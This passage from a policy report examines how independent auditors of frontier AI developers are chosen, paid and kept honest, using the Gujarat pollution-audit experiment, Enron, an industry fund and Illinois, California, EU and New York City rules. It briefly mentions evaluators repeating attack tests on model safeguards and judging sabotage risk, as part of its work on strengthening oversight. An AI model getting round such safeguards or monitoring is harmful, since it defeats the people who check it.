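Reported pollution jumped at the assigned auditors' factories just as the accuracy bonus began, but not at the other factories, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. However, the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work had recently been checked also became more accurate at the factories that still hired them directly. This tentatively suggests that the repeat readings mattered too.

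Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depended on each other. Paying auditors from a pool doesn't help much if the factory can still pick a lenient one, and random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. Even an auditor assigned at random and paid enough from a pool could keep the whole fee and invent the readings if nobody checked them.

Gujarat has since adopted the reform without one of these parts. In 2015 the regulator began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, for a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, which announced the change, said that the auditors' work would also be double-checked. But 3ie reported that, as of 2019, nobody was repeating readings at the factories and officials only scrutinised the reports. The experiment cannot show how well this version works.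 Regulators in the states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied Gujarat's system and left their own unchanged.

### Enron and the limits on consulting

The United States took a different approach to financial auditing. It let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors but restricted what else those auditors could sell them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, writing in Tech Policy Press, say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron's collapse in 2001 wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

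In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limited the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audited and created a body to oversee auditors. The SEC issued rules in 2003 that restricted non-audit work and required its disclosure. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of mandatory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

These restrictions removed one reason for an auditor to please its client, but left another, the audit fee. Andersen would have lost that fee too if it had lost Enron as a client, so it is hard to say how much the consulting mattered.

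Research on credit ratings gives more direct evidence about client payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Griffin and Tang that compared two teams within one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the gap predicted later downgrades. Neither study was an experiment, but both fit the Gujarat results.

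The case for rotation looks weaker, at least when the client still chooses the auditor. Gujarat already had its three-year limit, and auditors misreported anyway. Rotation can stop an auditor and a client from growing too close, but the client can still replace one lenient auditor with another. Duflo and colleagues suggest it might be better to assign financial auditors for more than a year at a time, because a new auditor needs time to learn how a client works. The same would apply to evaluators embedded in an AI company.

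Some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors became much more accurate when their incentives changed, which is encouraging. But they spent only about three days a year at each factory, whereas an embedded evaluator may work alongside a developer's staff for months. Better incentives might not work as well on evaluators who know the staff that closely.

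### What a second evaluator could check

The engineering colleges could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant in the same way. Evaluators can check some AI results similarly. If one evaluator reports that an attack method got past a model's safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts, another can repeat the test on the same version with the same settings. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices meant to make such results easier to reproduce. A second evaluator could also read the same records to check a factual claim about the developer, such as whether it kept its monitoring switched on.

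A judgement that the risk of sabotage is "low" can't be checked against a second measurement as a pollution reading can. Two honest evaluators may disagree, or agree because they share a mistaken assumption. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would then reward an evaluator for guessing what the second one would say. The bonus could work for test results and for forecasts with a deadline, such as METR's prediction of how capable OpenAI's agents would become within six months. It would not work for estimates of the chance of a rare disaster, because years without one would fit both a very low risk and a fairly worrying one.

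Rechecking the numbers would also miss the kind of softening METR has admitted to, such as leaving out an unflattering claim. To catch that, the second evaluator would have to read the evidence and write its own summary before seeing the first evaluator's.

The number of checks would need to change as well. Gujarat's auditors submitted thousands of readings, so checking a fifth of them put most auditors at real risk of discovery. An AI evaluator that wrote five reports a year, each with a one-in-five chance of being checked, would have a 33 per cent chance of going the whole year without a check. Repeating a random fifth of the tests in every report would be better.

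### Random assignment with few evaluators

In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the factories in the study. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised organisations testing frontier AI for safety probably had only a few hundred full-time staff doing that work. These organisations also focus on particular subjects, such as deception or biological risks, so a random draw for any one subject might include only two or three of them.

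Choosing at random between even two evaluators could help. Suppose three are qualified to test a model for biological risks, and one must withdraw because it does other business with the developer. If a public body picks at random between the other two each time, each can expect half of the work regardless of what it wrote last time, so neither gains anything from a reputation for leniency. The developer might get the evaluator that knows its systems less well, but a two-year assignment would give that evaluator time to learn.

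METR relies on donations, so a guaranteed assignment, unlike a pooled fee, would ease the pressure on it to stay on good terms with developers.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, recommends giving early access to a group of auditors whom the developer has not selected. With a group, the result would depend less on which auditor happened to be chosen, but each audit would occupy more of the few auditors available.

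*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers having a public body appoint private auditors. This would reduce conflicts of interest and draw on a wider range of skills than the public body has. But the extra bureaucracy could cause delays, and private auditors might need security clearances or get less access than a public authority would. An appointed auditor could still have a conflict of interest if it sold other services to the developer. For example, random assignment would not have removed Accenture's joint sales business with Anthropic. An assignment system would therefore have to exclude evaluators with ties like that.

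Assigning evaluators also requires a way to make developers accept them. Gujarat's factories had to use their assigned auditors, and the regulator could shut down a factory that filed no audit. Even so, about 30 per cent of the factories in the study filed none in a given year. A voluntary AI scheme would have much less power, because a developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could refuse access.

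### A common fund for AI assessments

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they then estimated at $10 million to $50 million for a top company, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Four such companies would contribute $40 million to $200 million a year. That would be a large sum for this field, since Brundage and colleagues put the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at £66 million.

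An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, rotate them between companies and give them a protected way to report interference. It would also punish companies that retaliated.

This would be a clear improvement on direct payment, because a developer could no longer reward a lenient assessor with another contract. But capital spending is an awkward basis for the contribution, since a developer that rents its computers could pay much less than an equally advanced one that buys them. A levy on all spending on AI computing, rented or owned, would be fairer.

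A voluntary fund would also still depend on the companies as a group. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. If the fund's assessors published several harsh reports in a row, the members could all contribute less the following year. A compulsory levy, or contributions that companies had to commit several years in advance, would make this harder.

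The proposal also lets the fund choose the assessor instead of drawing one at random. That makes sense when an assessment needs rare skills, but a fund that wanted to keep its contributors could avoid the strictest assessors. In Gujarat, software assigns the auditors, and neither they nor the regulator can influence the choice. The fund could get most of this protection by deciding which assessors were qualified and then drawing among them at random. It would also need to pay for repeat tests. Koivula and Tlaie mention having a second person check an assessor's work, but they don't set aside money for another organisation to repeat some of it.

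### Other ways to pay

People have been looking for an alternative to client payment in AI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) called for a task force on how to conduct and fund outside audits. It described one option, a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and private bodies compete to design and carry out the oversight. But if developers could choose among these bodies, they could shop for the most lenient, as Gujarat's factories did. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favoured having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund.

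Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work. They found little evidence about which payment model works best, but wanted to see progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

Governments and philanthropists already pay for some of the work. In September 2025, Britain announced an £11 million fund for new ways of checking AI systems, according to the OECD. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has invited proposals to improve AI evaluations, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million. This money does not come from the developer being assessed, but a short grant can leave an evaluator looking for its next funder before it has learned how a developer works.

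Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a strong reason to want accurate reports. They have paid for inspections before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect everything from cars to medical devices.

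A boiler explosion is a local accident that an insurer can afford to cover, but an AI failure could harm people in many countries at once. An insurer will care about that harm only if its policy covers it and the law makes the developer pay, so Koivula and Tlaie also want clearer liability laws. An insurer that covered only data theft, for example, would have little reason to pay for a test of whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon.

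An insurer may also have no interest in publishing the evaluator's report. It needs the report to set a premium, and could lose a customer if publication embarrassed the developer. The contract between the insurer and the evaluator would have to guarantee publication, or the public might learn only that the developer had bought a policy.

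## Laws that define an independent AI auditor

An Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California has passed two laws about AI auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. The European Union's code of practice and the White House accord also call for outside evaluation, but companies choose whether to sign them. These texts define independence differently, so an evaluator that also sells consulting to the developer would meet some of the definitions but not others.

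### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its audit requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The first audits are due from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first crosses these thresholds, whichever is later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), notes that California and New York also have frontier AI laws but do not require independent audits.

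The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model, and avoid materially false statements about risk. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document their safety work to making them demonstrate it.

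The developer writes the framework, which has to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds and responses to incidents, but the Act sets no minimum standard for most of them. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons but does not say what result would stop a release. If it releases a model despite an alarming result, an honest auditor might still have to report that the developer complied. A developer could also weaken its framework before an audit, though it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

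The Act gives auditors a legal right to evidence, which most AI evaluators lack. They get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying or require auditors to read the material on its premises. These restrictions must protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, but the Act does not name anyone to settle disputes over whether a restriction goes too far. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked under similar limits and could not go back to the evidence while writing.

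An auditor will also want employees to speak openly. The Act protects employees responsible for handling safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal officials or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list the auditor. A separate clause protects good-faith disclosure of any violation of the Act without saying who must receive it. It might therefore cover an engineer who told the auditor that the company had broken its framework, but it might not cover one who described something worrying but legal. After OpenAI's three dismissals in October, a cautious employee would probably want clearer protection.

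Illinois would let developers follow a future federal rule instead of its own, but only if that rule required independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Congress could still override the state law.

### California's rules for auditors

California approved both of its laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish, but not testing how well its model can hack.

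AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on employment. An individual may not seek, negotiate for or accept employment with the audited company while working on the audit. A METR evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic while METR assessed the company. If that assessment had been a covered audit, the evaluator would have had to end the talks or leave the project. AB 1405 also bars former employees of the company from an audit for 12 months if they had material responsibility for its subject. A former salesperson could still take part, which seems sensible when so few people are qualified.

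An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped that part. An auditor can therefore ask a developer for a job soon after signing a favourable report on it.

SB 813 creates a more selective status. By 2028 a state agency must write criteria for designating some auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". No company has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Designated organisations must report each year on their methods and on any funding changes relevant to their independence. The public could learn more about evaluators' donors from these reports than most evaluators now disclose, although the reports don't have to include a full list of donors.

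The original bill would have given developers a much stronger reason to get certified. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) said the March 2025 version would provide "civil immunity" for harm from models certified by a private body. In an early version summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person could try to rebut it. Either arrangement would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to a developer. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

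Auditors may spend 2027 preparing for the work, because Illinois does not require any audits until 2028 and California's registry can open as late as 2029. However, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in MLex (2026), expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### The EU code and the White House accord

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that don't sign the code can show compliance another way. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to have independent external evaluators test those models for severe risks, in addition to running their own tests.

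The code has two main exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds no evaluator has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable in a small field, but a company might also get no applicants because it offered poor terms.

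The code protects against one kind of interference better than the American laws do. Signatories may not store or analyse an evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder for them to work out the findings before a draft exists.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and its phrase "independent external auditor or evaluator" does not specify what makes an auditor independent. A company could keep the pledge by hiring either a business partner or a nonprofit that takes no money from developers.

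The table sets out the two states' laws and the EU code.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers be audited? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | Only if they sign, with exceptions |
| Who may audit | A third party with demonstrated competence | Registered auditors | Any auditor, but the state designates some as verification organisations | Evaluators with relevant expertise and adequate security |
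| Ties that disqualify | A financial interest in either direction | Relationships likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; some past and future jobs | The agency must consider dependence, control and conflicts of interest | Dependence on the company, or its control over conclusions |
| Who selects and pays | The developer, but pay cannot depend on the result | Not specified; reasonable pay is allowed | Not specified; the assessed company may pay market rates | The developer selects |
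| Developer's power over the report | May redact on listed grounds | Not specified | Not specified | Confidentiality duties apply, but evaluators control publication |
| What the public gets | A summary and the redacted report | Information about the auditor | The criteria for designation | Sometimes a summary of the developer's own risk report |

All four laws leave the choice of auditor to the developer. Three allow the developer to pay the auditor, and the two that address how pay is set forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. Factories in Gujarat got false audit reports without such fees because they could hire a different auditor the following year.

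### An auditor that also sells consulting

Suppose one division of a consulting firm charged an AI developer $8 million last year to design the developer's procedure for handling safety incidents. The firm's other division now offers to audit the developer for a flat fee of $2 million.

In Illinois, a developer may not hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The Act does not define a financial interest. If the term covers only shares and loans, a developer could hire a firm with which it does $8 million of other business. If it also covers that business, the firm may be barred, though it could point out that the Act lets a developer pay a third party "for its services". The Act also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which in accounting include limits on consulting. It is unclear how a court would apply those limits to AI auditing,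 which has hardly any agreed standards of its own.

The audit report might not reveal the problem either. It has to list the conflicts of interest of the "personnel involved in the audit" and describe the firm's procedures for managing conflicts. The people in the second division may have no conflicts of their own, so a reader could finish the report without learning about the $8 million.

AB 1405 is much clearer. It bars an auditor from evaluating its own work, including any process it materially designed for the audited company, so the firm could not audit the incident procedure. If the $8 million had instead paid for marketing advice, the firm would have to show that the consulting did not create a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" likely to compromise its judgement. That would be difficult, because the firm could lose consulting work worth four times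 the audit fee if the company disliked the audit.

The answer could be different for a licensed accounting firm. AB 1405 treats accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, which set separate limits on consulting for audit clients. This avoids giving accountants two sets of rules, but it also means that two firms with the same consulting contract could face different independence tests.

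SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether an auditor has "no operational or management dependence" on the company and whether it manages its financial conflicts. The EU code's definition also covers financial dependence. Large firms can pass tests of dependence more easily. The $10 million from both contracts would be 20 per cent of annual revenue for a firm that earns $50 million, but 0.02 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. The smaller firm would probably fail the EU test and the larger one would probably pass, although both would have the same reason to protect the consulting contract.

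Accenture could make this argument about Anthropic. A rule that bars a firm from auditing companies it does significant other business with, like the one in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, would address the conflict more directly than a test of dependence.

### Who publishes the Illinois report

An Illinois auditor has to describe and explain any material deviation from the developer's framework, such as releasing a model a week before finishing a review that the framework required, and recommend improvements. The auditor then gives the signed report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy.

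The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information. These limits are much tighter than those OpenAI accepted in the Hugging Face inquiry.

However, the developer is the first to decide what meets those limits. Officials can request the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds. The attorney general, who alone can sue under the Act, may therefore have to decide whether a redaction was justified without seeing what it covers. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the audit provisions do not require the developer to hand one over. The attorney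 general could presumably demand one once a lawsuit began.

The Act also gives the auditor no right to publish anything or to tell readers whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo secured that right in its agreement with OpenAI, and METR has often exercised it. An Illinois auditor could ask for the same terms, but the developer may impose confidentiality requirements and can choose an auditor that does not ask for them. Requiring every report to include the auditor's own statement about the redactions would solve this problem while revealing little confidential information.

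The Act does not mention drafts. The parties could agree to let the developer check a draft for factual errors, such as a wrong release date. But a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, so it would have a strong reason to get "material deviation" changed to "minor delay". Whether anyone learned of such a change would depend on the contract, because the Act requires the developer to keep only the final report, whereas stock analysts' firms must also keep their drafts.

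The developer also publishes the summary, and could put the late review at the end, after a page of praise for its other controls. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, which should prevent an outright denial. It would be harder to prove that a true but flattering summary was misleading.

California's AB 1405 requires an auditor's report to describe what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. The public may never see these disclosures, because the auditor gives the report to the audited company and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

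### Local Law 144 in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must commission and pay for an independent audit for race and sex bias and publish the results.

The auditor divides the tool's selection rate for each group by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. American employers usually worry about ratios below 0.80, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. The law does not set a passing score or require employers to stop using a biased tool.

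*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reports on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Data & Society, an American institute. The researchers interviewed auditors and other people who knew the law. The report gives the total as 15 interviews with 17 people in one place and 17 interviews with 15 people in another. The researchers could find only about 20 published audits in a city with some 200,000 employers, and some audits that employers had published had since disappeared.

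The other 199,980 employers did not necessarily break the law. Many do not use such tools, and others had decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist" or replace human decisions, and one interviewee pointed out that an employer could always say that a person made the final click. The public cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is exempt, never commissioned one, or withheld it because it disliked the result.

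At least a few employers seem to have been in the last group. Groves found that some clients chose not to publish their completed audits. One interviewee said that everybody was scared of publishing a ratio below 0.80, because it could be grounds for a lawsuit. Fines for breaking the law were $500 to $1,500 a day, and some clients preferred to wait and see whether the city would impose them. For an employer with a bad result, not publishing could well have been cheaper than complying.

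The auditors had trouble getting data as well. Some employers had no records of applicants' sex or race, and the company that sold the tool did not always want to help. One auditor described a client that assumed a 50/50 split between men and women because that was roughly the split in the American population. Firms also disagreed about what an independent auditor could do. Some only helped clients prepare for an audit and thought it would be wrong to conduct the audit too, while others conducted the audit and advised clients on fixing the problems.

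The law did give auditors a standard test, and some companies adopted wider safeguards they might not have considered otherwise. One interviewee compared the law to the first pancake, which usually comes out badly but improves the ones that follow.

Illinois has avoided several of these mistakes. Its revenue and computing thresholds leave less room for a company to claim that the law doesn't cover it. Auditors have a right to the evidence, and the state will publish a list of large developers that have filed the required disclosures, so it should be fairly easy to notice if one of them has not published an audit. A developer also has to send the report to the attorney general, which makes a bad report harder to hide.

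The fines may still be too low. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the audit duty covers, one with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. If an audit cost $5 million, a developer could save money by skipping it and paying the fine. Bad publicity would probably deter most developers from doing so, but concern for their reputations was apparently not enough to make all of New York's employers comply.

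### Who would check the auditors

The Illinois Act sets no penalty for an auditor that writes a careless or dishonest report. In *Outsider Oversight*, Deb Raji and colleagues had proposed a national audit oversight board to accredit AI auditors and hold them to common standards. Groves similarly recommended, based on the New York interviews, a body with the power to certify auditors and check their work.

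California can remove a registered auditor for breaking AB 1405 or suspend a verification organisation's designation. But under AB 1405 the state may investigate when it receives a complaint, and the people most likely to have read the report work for the auditor or the audited company. A developer has no reason to complain about a lenient auditor but might complain about a strict one. The law helps by protecting auditors' employees who report violations. Regular inspections of a random sample of audits would help more, because they would not depend on complaints.

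One of the two main objections to accreditation is that it can protect firms already in the business. If a board required auditors to have completed three audits of frontier models, only organisations that developers had already given access would qualify, so developers' past choices would determine who could audit them in future. AB 1405's registration fees cannot exceed the state's reasonable costs, but a small nonprofit would still have to document its procedures and keep records for ten years. A large accounting firm already has staff for that work, and it gets the exemption for accountants. A board could reduce established firms' advantage by giving newcomers provisional accreditation and inspecting their first few audits closely.

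The other objection is that the industry could capture the board. SB 813 requires the state to set up working groups on its standards and criteria that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know things about frontier models that few officials do, so excluding them would probably produce worse rules. But they would also help decide who may judge their employers. The state could take their advice on technical methods and leave the rules on conflicts of interest to people who do not work for AI companies.

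Industry groups also opposed AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public hearings, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without standards would lead to questionable audits and "breed distrust". The concern is fair because a customer could mistake a registration number for a sign of quality. California addresses it with a notice on the registry that registration is not an endorsement, and a rule that auditors must follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available."
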